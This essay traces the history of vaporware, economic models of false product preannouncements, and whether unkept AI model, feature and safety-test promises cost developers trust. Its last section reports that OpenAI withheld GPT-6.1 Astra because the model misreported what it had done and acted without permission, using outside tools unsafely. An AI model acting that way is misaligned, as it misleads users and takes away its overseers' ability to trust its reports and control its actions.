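# Vaporware and AI announcements: do unkept promises about models and safety cost developers trust?

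## What vaporware was, and what AI companies announce in advance

Vaporware is software or hardware that a company announces and then ships very late, abandons, or never builds. The word comes from the personal-computer industry of the early 1980s, when firms showed off programs months or years before anyone could buy them. AI companies also announce products in advance, such as new models or parental controls, and make promises about their own conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Customers, rivals and governments make plans based on these announcements, so it matters whether a company that fails to deliver faces consequences, and in particular whether people trust its next announcement less.

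### Where the word came from

The usual story of the word "vaporware" begins in 1982 with Ann Winblad, who ran the accounting-software company Open Systems. Some of her products depended on Xenix, a Microsoft operating system, so she asked two Microsoft engineers, John Ulett and Mark Ursino, whether Microsoft planned to keep developing it. By her account, they told her that work had stopped, and one added, "Basically, it's vaporware." Winblad likened the idea to selling smoke. She passed the word on to Esther Dyson, who wrote an influential industry newsletter and published an article titled "Vaporware" in November 1983. Dyson defined the term as "good ideas incompletely implemented" and described three heavily advertised programs whose demonstrations at COMDEX, the big computer trade show in Las Vegas, fell short of the advertising.

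The blog post *Vaporware* (2013), by a self-described former Microsoft engineer who was one of about eight people working on Xenix, disputes part of this account. The engineer says that Ulett and Ursino were marketers, that Microsoft kept working on Xenix until 1987, and that the remark to Winblad probably meant Microsoft intended to keep its promise but had nobody working on it at that moment. The engineer was not at the meeting and wrote three decades later, so this guess about what the two men meant deserves little weight. The date is harder to dismiss, since people generally remember whether their own project went on for another five years. Winblad understood the first vaporware to be a product Microsoft had dropped, while the engineer thinks it was probably a promise Microsoft still meant to keep.

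The practice is older than the word. The operating software for IBM's System/360 mainframe came six months late in the 1960s, and in 1969 the US Justice Department accused IBM of announcing a computer early to hurt a competitor. Dyson's article gave the trade press a label, and editors used it freely. One of them, Stewart Alsop, began publishing a regular list of late products in 1985. That same year James Fawcette, editor of the trade weekly *InfoWorld*, was already complaining that overuse had made the word meaningless.

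### Late, stalled, and never built

Microsoft announced Windows 1.0, a graphical program for the IBM PC, in autumn 1983. Steve Ballmer, then a vice president, gave four successive release dates, beginning with April 1984, and Time's *Computers* reported in February 1986 that Microsoft had missed them all. In June 1985 he told reporters that Windows would ship "before the snow falls", and Microsoft met that deadline with a day to spare. At the release party, Alsop gave Bill Gates a Golden Vaporware award while "The Impossible Dream" played.

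People usually put the Windows delay at eighteen months, which is roughly the time from April 1984 to its release. Slippage, the time between the announced and actual release dates, depends heavily on which announced date one uses. Windows was on time when measured against Ballmer's fifth date. A company that keeps issuing new dates will look punctual to anyone who has forgotten the old ones, so slippage should be measured from the first date.

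Windows also gives an early reason to doubt that lateness hurts a developer. At a 2004 panel of software veterans (Computer History Museum, 2015), Dan Fylstra recalled the launch of his company's VisiOn, a forerunner of Windows. By his count it shipped four months late (*InfoWorld* at the time made it more than a year), and the reaction was "really negative". When Windows came out two years late, as he remembered it, people hardly minded because they had got used to delays. Another panellist, Morgan, said instead that Dyson knew Gates personally and gave him more leeway. On either account, the reaction had little to do with how late the product was. Both men were speaking from memory about twenty years later, though, and Fylstra had been on the losing side.

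The game studio 3D Realms announced Duke Nukem Forever in April 1997 as the sequel to a hit and planned to release it in 1998. For the next twelve years, the studio kept delaying the game to add newer features, as faster PCs allowed competing games to look better. In May 2009, 3D Realms shut down with the game unfinished. Techdirt's *Behind The Scenes Of The Duke Nukem Vaporware Party And Demise* (2009) described it as vaporware's "lifetime achievement" winner many times over. Others revived the game, which came out in June 2011, and most critics disliked it. The studio had been working on a real game and could not bring itself to stop, so the delays did not require anyone to lie.

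Ovation was never built in the form its makers advertised. Ovation Technologies, founded in Massachusetts in December 1982, promised a suite of office programs that would work together and compete with Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet. It raised several million dollars, signed a distribution deal with Tandy, and held a news conference at the restaurant on top of the World Trade Center. One member of the 2004 panel remembered *InfoWorld* naming Ovation product of the year. The company filed for bankruptcy by the end of 1984 without shipping anything, and its executives later admitted faking the demonstration to raise money to finish the program.

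How they faked the demonstration is less certain. Goodhew, another of the panellists, went to the Ovation stand late one afternoon, when the salespeople were away, and asked a developer how the parts fitted together. The developer told him that these were more or less mock-up slides and that the team hadn't designed the integration yet. Michael Kolowich, formerly of Lotus, thought he remembered a wire running to a minicomputer behind a curtain. In both accounts, visitors saw something other than the program on sale, but the details don't quite match, perhaps because there was more than one demonstration.

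### Whether intent matters

Writers on vaporware have never agreed on whether Microsoft, 3D Realms and Ovation all did the same thing. In January 1995 a federal judge reviewing a settlement with Microsoft asked the government about vaporware, and its lawyers replied in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum Of The United States Of America* that the word "has no single precise meaning". They quoted two dictionary definitions, neither of which mentions intent. One covers software that may never materialize, and the other, from a dictionary published by Microsoft's own press, covers software that misses its release date by a long way.

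Economists tend to include intent or falsehood in their definitions of vaporware. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, defines it as the "untruthful" preannouncement of a new version of a product. Orrison (1997), in *Comment*, was replying to another economist, Stephan Levy, who had used the word for everything from honest forecasts that turned out wrong to deliberate falsehoods. She thought this led to confusion and, because antitrust law is concerned with strategy, kept "vaporware" for the deliberate cases and called honest mistakes "fumbleware". Popular usage can be narrow in a different way. Biba, in *17 Unforgettable Vaporware Products*, uses the word for products that a company develops, advertises and then abandons without releasing.

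The choice of definition changes which cases count. Biba's excludes Windows 1.0 and, since 2011, Duke Nukem Forever. Ovation is the only case that fits Orrison's with any confidence, because nobody has shown that Ballmer disbelieved his own dates. Even Ovation is an uncertain fit. Its executives knew the demonstration was false, but they seem to have sincerely wanted to build the product and may only have been too optimistic about doing so.

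The wide sense of vaporware is more useful for asking about trust, because a customer can see that a product is late long before anyone can prove what its maker believed. In this sense, vaporware is an announced product that is seriously late, was abandoned or never existed, whatever the reason. It is called intentional vaporware if the maker knows the announcement is false when making it. All three cases are vaporware in the wide sense, but only Ovation comes with an admission that would classify it as intentional.

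### Why honest companies announce early

Every case of vaporware starts with a preannouncement, a public statement about a product made well before anyone can obtain it. Most preannouncements are not frauds, and buyers would be worse off without them. *Beware of Vaporware* (1994), by the law professor Robert Prentice and the lawyer John Langmore, explains that corporate customers have to choose equipment and set aside money for it well ahead of time. A planning manager at Nabisco, the food company, wanted to know whether software developers were heading in the same direction as his firm. Another commercial customer had learned to discount the announced dates, which companies seldom met, but he still liked early announcements because they helped him plan.

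Outside developers need notice even more than customers do. Few people will buy a new computer that has no programs, and nobody will write programs for a machine they haven't heard of, so the manufacturer has to announce it before it goes on sale. Retailers and suppliers also need time to prepare, and investors want evidence that a company has a product coming.

New kinds of products are also hard to explain before they exist. Daniel Bricklin, co-creator of the VisiCalc spreadsheet, told Time that there was nothing wrong with vaporware, because nobody had understood what he was talking about until he wrote the program. To help others with this problem, he had created a tool for building convincing demonstrations of software that did not yet exist, though he admitted the tool was not quite ready for market. It could help an honest inventor explain an idea, but it would have been equally useful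 to Ovation.

Preannouncements are hard to judge from outside because the same statement can help customers plan and slow a competitor's sales, which Prentice and Langmore also list as a reason for making one. The Department of Justice took the view that antitrust law should leave a company alone unless it knows its statement is false, because good-faith information about future products helps people decide what to buy. That tolerance also allows a good deal of vaporware. According to Prentice and Langmore, more than 130 companies preannounced notebook computers at COMDEX in 1990, and fewer than 50 delivered one. The count comes from an October 1991 newspaper report, so some of the others may have shipped later, but even allowing for that, a great many did not.

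### What AI developers announce

AI developers make at least four kinds of early announcement, and only two of them are about products in the ordinary sense.

The most familiar kind of announcement is the model release. In April 2025 Meta presented Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama family, while still training it. Developers also announce safety features, which are protective functions built into a product that users can see when they arrive. In September 2025 OpenAI said that parents would be able to link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenage children's accounts within a month. Outsiders can check either kind of announcement as a Windows customer did in 1984, by writing down the date and waiting to see whether the product or feature arrives.

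A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do something now or will be able to by some date. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Even after the date has passed, someone checking a claim like that has to decide which code counts and have access to it.

Finally, developers make safety commitments, which are public promises about their own conduct. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to research on keeping control of AI systems much smarter than people. Keeping such a promise doesn't involve delivering a product to customers, so no product is missing if the company breaks it.

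### The argument to be tested

People who call an unkept AI promise "vaporware" are usually doing more than insulting it. They are suggesting that the software industry has been through this before, and that what disciplined software companies would discipline AI companies too. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Failed announcements cost their makers trust.
2. AI announcements fail in ways comparable to software announcements.
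3. A safety commitment resembles an announced product in the respects that matter.
4. Remedies that worked on software announcements would work on safety commitments.

If all four hold, there are tested ways to make AI developers keep their safety promises, and developers have a commercial reason to keep them even if no one forces them to.

The first premise is about credibility cost, the loss a company suffers because people believe its later announcements less. Fylstra's recollection of Windows is slight evidence against the premise. The damage from vaporware may also have fallen on the industry as a whole. Time reported in 1986 that late products had dented the credibility of "the technology" and frightened investors. If the whole industry suffers the loss, the company responsible bears only part of it.

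The second premise looks safest for models and safety features, which come with dates. The third is much more doubtful. People waiting for Windows in 1984 knew they didn't have it, but the public can't tell as easily whether a company ran the tests it promised. The detection probability, the chance that outsiders learn of a broken commitment, may therefore be far lower. Delays also matter more for tests, because a test promised before a model's release loses most of its point if the company runs it afterwards, whereas Windows was still useful eighteen months late.

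The fourth assumes that something did curb vaporware in software. Eleven years after Dyson's article, Prentice and Langmore knew of several attempts to curb it and still called it endemic. Ten years after that, on the Computer History Museum panel, the journalist Jeff Tarter remarked that one didn't see much of it any more. He relied on anecdote and didn't explain what had changed.

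## When a false announcement pays

The economists Franklin Fisher, John McGowan and Joen Greenwood argued in *Folded, Spindled, and Mutilated* (1983), their book on the government's antitrust case against IBM, that a firm that breaks its promises soon loses credibility and sales. They thought only a deliberately false announcement could harm competition, and they called that "highly improbable" because the liar would have to go on doing business with a tarnished reputation. Fisher had been IBM's chief economic witness, so he was not a neutral observer. Still, if the argument is right, companies do lose trust when they fail to deliver what they announced, and fear of that loss keeps most of them honest.

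A lie can damage a company's reputation and still be worth telling if it brings in more than the reputation was worth. Later economists built models to find out when this happens. Each model is a simplified game in which companies and their listeners all do what benefits them most. The results depend heavily on who is listening (customers, rivals or both) and on what a company loses by lying.

### Cashing in a reputation

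Stephan Levy, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote about customers in his essay *Vaporware* (1995). In his model, two firms sell equivalent products, and each becomes more useful as more people own it, as a word processor does when colleagues can open the same files. Economists call this a network effect. Firm A will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5, and only A knows which. Firm B will never release one.

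Customers expect everyone to want A's product once the upgrade arrives, so they start joining A one period early, at a price above cost. A false announcement is meant to make them join even sooner. If A can't deliver until date 5 but persuades people that the upgrade is due at date 3, many of them join at date 2, and B loses those sales.

Lying hurts A only because customers revise their beliefs when date 3 arrives without an upgrade. If they thought an early release likely to begin with, this revision comes too late to matter, because A already has so many users that its product is the better buy even for people who now know it lied. If they were sceptical from the start, they don't join early whatever A announces, so A gains nothing from a false date and gives the true one. Levy describes successful vaporware as a firm "cashing in on its reputation" for telling the truth.

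In Levy's model, a good reputation makes lying profitable, and firms with bad reputations are honest because nobody would believe their lies. Fisher and his co-authors, by contrast, expected a good reputation to restrain a company.

The general idea is sounder than the exact cut-offs. One of Levy's proofs wrongly assumes that customers who give date 4 less than a one-in-three chance will still give it less than even odds after ruling out date 3. For example, a customer might give date 3 a 45 percent chance, date 4 a 32 percent chance and the remaining date 23 percent. After ruling out date 3, that customer would give date 4 a 58 percent chance.

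The model also fits the history of Windows poorly. In the model, no firm lies twice, because once one lie has been exposed, a second would raise more doubt than it would attract business. Microsoft missed four successive dates, which looks more like repeated over-optimism than repeated lying. Levy left honest mistakes out of the model. He expected that including them would lead some firms to tell the truth more often, but that the slowest firms might lie more, because customers who know that schedules slip are more forgiving.

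### Bluffing a rival

A false announcement can also deter rivals, because a company may give up on a competing product if it thinks someone else will get there first. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao modelled this bluff in *Truth or Consequences* (2001) and found that only firms with intermediate development costs use it. A firm with low costs has no need to bluff, because it will build the product anyway. A firm with very high costs is presumably so far from delivering that the penalty for a false announcement outweighs the gain.

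In another paper titled *Vaporware* (2010), Jay Pil Choi, Eirik Gaard Kristiansen and Jae Nahm object that Bayus and his colleagues assumed this penalty for a false announcement, without deriving it from how anyone reacts to the announcement. The model can therefore show which firms would bluff if there were a penalty, but it is not evidence for Fisher's view that there is one.

Haan also modeled announcements aimed at rivals. In that model, every established firm claims to have a new version of its product, whether or not it has one, so a rival learns nothing from the claim. Consumers can be worse off even when the claim is true.

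Bayus and his colleagues also compared announced and actual release dates for 123 products from 1985 to 1995. The products shipped 3.5 months late on average, a much shorter delay than that of Windows. They found no correlation between the length of the delay and how far ahead a firm had announced the date (r = 0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Companies did not miss their release dates by more when they announced earlier. If they had been honestly trying to forecast, they should have, because a release two years away is harder to predict than one two months away. To the researchers, this suggested that the difficulty of forecasting was not the main cause of the delays and that some of the announcements were deliberately false.

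This inference is weaker than it looks, because ordinary over-optimism can produce the same numbers. Suppose every company underestimates the final round of testing by three or four months. Without any company lying, products will then come out three or four months late whether they were announced two years or two months ahead. Companies also choose when to announce. If they give early dates only for products whose schedules they understand well, and announce the difficult ones near the end, that better understanding could offset the extra uncertainty of a distant date.

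With 123 products, the result is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.2. Slippage can be calculated only for products that eventually ship, so the average excludes cases like Ovation. The data are evidence against one explanation in which the company is honest and its errors grow steadily with the length of the forecast. But they don't distinguish a company that knew its date was false from one that was always a bit too hopeful.

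Evidence from inside companies suggests that delays have both deliberate and accidental causes. In *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan used data from managers in computer hardware, software and telecommunications to explain delays by a firm's motives for delaying, its constraints and opportunities to do so, and its ability to deliver. If motives matter, some delays are deliberate, but a firm that chose to delay a product may still have believed the date when it announced it. Ability matters too, as one would expect if many firms were trying to be on time and failing.

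### How talk that costs nothing can still inform

A preannouncement is usually cheap talk, meaning a statement that costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm show that customers should still sometimes take it into account. Their model is the most careful attempt to derive the reputational penalty that Fisher had in mind.

The listeners are again customers, who can buy an existing product now or wait for a new one. If they buy now, they can't buy the new one later. The company already knows whether its new product will be good or mediocre, but customers find out only when it arrives. Either way, the company wants them to wait. If this happens only once, every company will announce a good product, whichever kind it has, so customers learn nothing from the announcement. Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker may say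 anything and the listener sensibly ignores it.

The result can change if the company will be back with a second product. Companies in the model differ in research ability, which is their chance of producing something good each time. A company with a mediocre first product can admit it and lose some customers now, or lie and be found out when the product ships. It does better to be honest if

d × (extra customers who wait next time) × (expected profit on each next time) ≥ (extra customers who wait now) × (profit on each now).

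Here d is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar earned next time. The left side is the value of an honest reputation, and the right side is the gain from lying. More capable companies expect to make more from their second product, so they have more to lose. If d is high enough, companies above a certain level of capability tell the truth about a mediocre product, while the rest lie. An announcement of a good product is then partly informative, because the more capable companies make it only when it is true.

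These results partly support Fisher and his co-authors. Reputation keeps some companies honest, but deliberate lies are a normal part of the outcome. Customers are still better off on average than if nobody could announce anything, because they allow for the liars and sometimes learn something true. This depends on their understanding why a company might lie. Announcements about the last product in the model are worthless, because the company has no reputation to protect after it. With more products to come, or a large enough second market, even the least capable companies might be honest.

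Levy's firm has only one upgrade to sell, so it can sacrifice its reputation to sell it, whereas the firms in the later model will need theirs again. This suggests that a company would be more tempted to lie when it thinks one product will decide its future, no matter how long it has been honest.

The kind of reputation at stake also matters. Customers in the model punish a company caught lying because they conclude that it is probably one of the less capable ones and so expect less of its next product, not because they are indignant. If they already knew exactly how capable it was, they would learn nothing from the lie and the penalty would disappear. This may partly explain why people forgave Microsoft for Windows, although the veterans who remembered the launch gave other explanations.

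Network effects created the reward for lying in Levy's model, but they do not overturn these results. In *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects*, Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) found that customers still gained from announcements. Stronger network effects also give a company more reason to be honest in their model, because it loses more if customers refuse to wait for its next product.

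There is some evidence that investors discount announcements that cost a company little to make. A study described by emlyon, a French business school, sorted 149 preannouncements into 78 costly and 71 costless ones and looked at how share prices moved around each. The costless ones created little confidence among investors. But the raters identified costless announcements by phrases such as "minor changes" and costly ones by phrases such as "development cost". Investors may have believed the announcements of minor changes but not found them very important.

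### When customers and rivals both listen

Rivals usually hear what a company tells its customers, and this can make honesty profitable even if nobody punishes lies. Ofek and Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, considered an established firm that has privately estimated whether a new kind of product will sell, and a possible rival that has made its own estimate. If the established firm announces that it will develop the product, it may scare the rival off, but it also reveals that it thinks the market is promising.

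How well the firm forecasts determines which effect is stronger. If it forecasts poorly, the rival learns little from its optimism, so the firm can announce vaporware, products it doesn't intend to build, and hope to scare the rival away. A good forecaster announces truthfully if early publicity would persuade many customers to wait. If it has little to gain from customers hearing early, it keeps quiet even about products it is building, which Ofek and Turut call suddenware.

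The truthful case is surprising because the model includes no later penalty for lying. Instead, the rival's immediate reaction deters the firm. Suppose a firm respected for its forecasts has found a market unpromising but claims to be entering it anyway. The rival will believe the claim, take it as good news about the market, and invest more, and may then take business from the firm's existing product. *Technical Appendix for* (2012), the supplement to the paper, extends the model to cases where rivals don't know how good the firm's forecasts are, and all three strategies can still occur.

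### How likely detection has to be

Reputation can deter a lie only if people find out about it. In these models, everyone can always see whether the product arrives, so there is little need to discuss the chance of detection. That chance becomes important for announcements that are harder to check.

The following example uses invented numbers purely as an illustration. A bluff gains a company G now. A good name is worth r in each later period, the discount factor is d, and the detection probability is p. If outsiders learn of the bluff, the company loses its good name for good, starting next period. That loss is worth dr + d²r + d³r and so on, which adds up to dr / (1 − d). Honesty pays if

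p × d × r / (1 − d) ≥ G.

Let G = 10, r = 2 and d = 0.9. The good name is then worth 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18, and honesty pays only if p is at least 10 / 18, or about 0.56. A company with a one-in-five chance of being caught would expect to lose 3.6 and gain 10. The required probability is quite sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Value of the good name lost | Detection probability needed for honesty to pay |
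| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 0.56 |
| The company cares less about the future (d = 0.8) | 8 | Bluffing pays even if detection is certain |
| Exposure comes five periods later | 10.6 | 0.94 |
| Exposure comes six periods later | 9.6 | Bluffing pays even if detection is certain |

A bluffer who is exposed late does nearly as well as one who is never exposed. Levy's firm also profits this way, because it has already won its customers by the time they learn the truth.

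The example also assumes that outsiders never mistake an honest failure for a bluff. In practice they often can't tell the two apart, so an honest company that runs late may lose its good name too. Deterrence then depends on how much more likely bluffers are to be punished than honest companies. If outsiders punish bluffers 80 percent of the time and honest announcers 30 percent of the time, lying adds only 50 percentage points to the risk. The expected extra loss is 9, so bluffing is still worthwhile even though most bluffers are punished. Punishing every late product harshly therefore encourages honesty less than one might hope.

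Mukherjee argues in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* that a watchful press and customers who share information online have made intentional vaporware too expensive in many industries. This may be right, but Mukherjee mostly assumes it, because the model includes a penalty for failing to deliver, partly to ensure that lying is unprofitable.

### Promises that outsiders can hardly check

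Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call a commitment "ex post verifiable" if others can detect a breach by observing how the game is played. Outsiders can check a promised release date this way, but they can check a promise to run safety tests only if the AI developer lets someone see the tests or an insider talks.

If the chance of detection in the example above were 0.1, a developer would gain 10 from a false promise and lose 1.8 on average. Reputation would barely deter false promises, and a careless developer would make the same promise as a careful one. This is the babbling equilibrium again, so listeners should learn nothing from the promise. If they believe it anyway, like Levy's trusting customers, the developer with the best reputation for safety can gain the most by promising falsely.

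Even being caught might not hurt a developer much. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm describe customers who turn away from a liar because they expect its next product to be worse. Someone who learns that a developer skipped a safety test hasn't learned that its model writes worse code, and may well keep using it. Honesty and ability don't always go together, and *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model of AI systems that may misreport how confident they are, treats them as separate traits. A broken safety promise is mainly evidence about honesty, so it would seriously hurt a developer only if customers, staff, investors or governments cared about honesty in its own right.

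The other check on lying, which Ofek and Turut found, is that a false claim about a market can draw in a competitor at once. This also seems unlikely to help here, because it is hard to see why a false promise to run safety tests would provoke a similar response, and rivals may just make the same promise.

This doesn't mean that developers break such promises. A developer may run every test because it is afraid of what its model might do, or because its staff would leave if it didn't. But outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that skips the tests, so it gets little credit for running them. A careful developer therefore has a commercial reason to allow outside checks that a careless developer has reason to refuse.

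## AI models and safety features announced before they were ready

Release dates are much easier to check than safety promises. The AI version of Apple's voice assistant, Siri, is probably the best-documented AI product to miss its release date, because buyers sued Apple over it.

### Apple's new Siri

Apple presented the new Siri in June 2024 at WWDC, its yearly developer conference, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. The assistant would draw on a person's messages and emails and carry out tasks inside other apps. According to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026), Apple promised the upgrades for the new iPhones that autumn. In its press release, however, Apple allowed for some features to arrive over the following year.

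Apple advertised the iPhone 16 with a new Siri that wasn't available when the phone went on sale in September 2024. PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* describes a commercial titled "More Personal Siri", in which the actor Bella Ramsey has forgotten the name of a man waving at a business event and gets it from Siri. In March 2025, after months of advertising, Apple postponed the features and pulled the ads, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). Apple released the new Siri as a beta test version in July 2026.

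The delay is about 22 months if measured from September 2024, longer than the figure usually given for Windows 1.0. If the press release is treated as the promise, Apple had until June 2025 and the delay is 13 months. Apple had also changed the design. Wccftech's *Apple Pays Quarter Of A Billion Dollars For Overpromising And Underdelivering* reports that in May 2026 Apple was still working on a chatbot-style Siri that used a customised version of Google's Gemini model. The version that reached users therefore probably differed from the 2024 design.

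Announcing a product early is usually risky for a company that has something to sell today. Wu and colleagues give the example of Osborne Computer, which announced its next machine too soon. Customers stopped buying the current one, and the company filed for bankruptcy. The researchers expected fear of this to keep companies closer to their announced dates. Apple had little to fear, because the new Siri would be a free update to its latest phones, which were already on sale or soon would be. Customers in Levy's model join a firm early because they expect its upgrade. Apple's announcement similarly gave people a reason to buy a phone right away, and those who did paid before they could find out that the update was late.

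### The lawsuits and the question of intent

Peter Landsheft filed the first consumer suit in March 2025, and seven related cases followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The buyers argued that Apple had misled them into paying extra for their phones. AppleInsider reports that the two sides settled in December 2025 and disclosed the terms on 5 May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million. Owners who file a claim would get $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people claim.

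According to The Next Web, about 36 million US owners are eligible, having bought an iPhone 16 or iPhone 15 Pro between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Divided among all of them, the fund comes to about $7 each before lawyers' fees. It could cover the headline payment of $25 on at most 10 million devices, so paying that amount depends on most owners not filing claims. The settlement also leaves open other litigation over Siri, including a suit that a shareholder, Eric Tucker, filed in June 2025, alleging that Apple made false statements about Siri that hurt its share price (MacTech, 2026).

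The new Siri was vaporware in the broad sense because it was seriously late. Nobody has established that it was intentional vaporware. Buyers alleged in their complaint that Apple had promoted capabilities that did not exist at the time, according to The Washington Times (2026). But *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, points out that the buyers never proved their claims in court and Apple admitted no wrongdoing. Companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the settlement payment is weak evidence of what Apple believed.

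Accounts differ on whether Apple's June 2024 Siri demonstration showed working software. The technology news site The Information reported in April 2025 that members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of some of the features shown. Two months later, Apple's heads of software and marketing told interviewers that the demonstration had used real software, but that it had then proved too unreliable to ship.

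Even if the demonstration was a mock-up, Apple may have believed its engineers would finish in time, as Ovation's executives perhaps did. The advertising is harder to defend than the original forecast, because Apple knew by September that it was selling the phones without the feature and kept advertising the feature for about six months. Whether that was defensible depends on how late Apple's managers expected the feature to be during those months, which has not been made public.

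### Other announcements with dates

The table below compares Siri with nine other well-known announcements from 2024 to 2026, most of them OpenAI's. The selection deliberately includes products that arrived on time. People remember missed dates better than punctual releases, so the share of late products here doesn't show how often AI companies are late. Slippage is the delay after the first date the company gave, and "missed" means that date passed without a release.

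| Announcement | First date given | What happened | Slippage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple: new Siri | Autumn 2024 | Beta in July 2026 | About 22 months |
| OpenAI: Media Manager, a tool for creators to keep their work out of AI training | By 2025 | Not out when 2025 began | Missed |
| OpenAI: o3-mini, a small reasoning model | Around the end of January 2025 | Released 31 January 2025 | None |
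| OpenAI: a model that anyone can download | June 2025 | Released 5 August 2025 | About five weeks |
| OpenAI: parental controls for ChatGPT | Within a month of 2 September 2025 | Released 29 September 2025 | None |
| OpenAI: age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 | December 2025 | Released 20 January 2026 in most countries | About three weeks |
| OpenAI: adult mode, which allows erotica for adults | December 2025 | Put off to the first quarter of 2026 | Missed |
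| xAI (Elon Musk's AI company): Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Not out by then | Missed |
| Meta: Llama 4 Behemoth | None | Postponed in 2025 | No date to measure from |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | None | Released 3 September 2026 | No date to measure from |

The two products that met a definite date, o3-mini and parental controls, were easier to forecast than most of the others. OpenAI had already built o3-mini when it gave the date about six weeks ahead. Parental controls are fairly conventional software for linking accounts and changing settings. Media Manager, by contrast, needed a way to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video wherever they appeared, and OpenAI said in its announcement that this would take new research.

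Outside pressure may also have helped OpenAI deliver its parental controls on time. The company promised them a week after it was sued by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. Wu and colleagues expected firms to keep closer to their dates when others can punish them for delay, though they meant business partners. One feature delivered on time isn't enough evidence to tell whether the pressure helped or the task was just easy.

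A company that never announces a release date cannot miss it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra and said only that it would release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It released the model less than a month later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Meta also gave no public release date for Behemoth.

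OpenAI attributed some of the delays in the table to safety work. In July 2025 its head, Sam Altman, postponed the downloadable model for the second time in four weeks. Particle's *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* gives extra safety tests as the reason. In a post that Awesome Capital (2025) reproduces, Altman explained that once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are out, "they can't be pulled back". Adult mode depended on another safety feature, age estimation, which OpenAI had begun testing ahead of the launch, according to Briefly's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*. Allowing erotica before the company could recognise children would have been worse than missing the launch date.

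### What has changed since the 1980s

Windows 1.0 was still worth releasing when it came out late, but AI models now replace one another so quickly that a late one may not be. Gangwar (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6 Astra had been 3.5 months late, like the average product in the study by Bayus and his colleagues, it would have come out after GPT-6.2 Astra, its replacement.

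A developer in this position may sensibly drop the late model and move on to the next one. Companies in slower industries have done the same. According to Wu and colleagues, Boeing responded to a new Airbus by announcing a stretched 747, withdrew it in favour of a faster aircraft called the Sonic Cruiser, and then put that on hold too. Slippage is a poor measure when products replace each other before they ship, because a cancelled product has no release date and its customers may still get something better soon afterwards.

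In the model by Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, a company tells the truth about one product so that customers will believe it about the next. This incentive should be stronger for a developer that releases a new model every two months, because it will soon need to be believed again. But customers may hardly remember a missed release date if a better model arrives soon afterward.

Customers also have less need to wait. In the week that OpenAI postponed its downloadable model for the second time, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which developers could download immediately. If people can get a similar product from a rival today, they won't wait long because of a false release date. Preannouncements are therefore less useful for delaying a competitor's sales than they were when changing software meant buying new programs and retraining staff.

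Siri is a partial exception because Apple was promising something its rivals couldn't supply. An iPhone owner could easily install ChatGPT, but Apple controls what other companies' apps may do on its phones. An outside chatbot couldn't search the owner's messages and operate other apps as the new Siri was supposed to.

Companies can also take AI features back after launch. A program on a floppy disk stayed with the customer, but developers run many AI features on their own servers and can change others with an update. In January 2025 Apple suspended AI summaries of news notifications, another part of Apple Intelligence, after they produced false headlines. Anyone recording only release dates would still count that feature as a promise kept. Being able to withdraw a feature also makes it less risky to release it early. Developers can't take back a model that people have already downloaded,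 which makes Altman's reason for the July 2025 delay plausible, although outsiders couldn't check what the extra tests involved.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been aiming to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

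Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ayobami, 2026, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*). The company would work on making later models safer instead.

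GPT-6.1 Astra seems not to count as vaporware in the wide sense only because OpenAI had kept quiet about it. The October date looks like an internal plan that the public learned about from the news of its cancellation. If OpenAI had announced the date in August, the model would belong with Grok 5 on any list of missed releases.

But holding back a model that fails its tests is the kind of conduct that safety frameworks call for. In these documents, developers name dangerous capability levels and set out what they will do when a model reaches them. Judging developers by their late and cancelled products would penalize OpenAI for withholding the model, but not a rival that skipped the tests and shipped on time.

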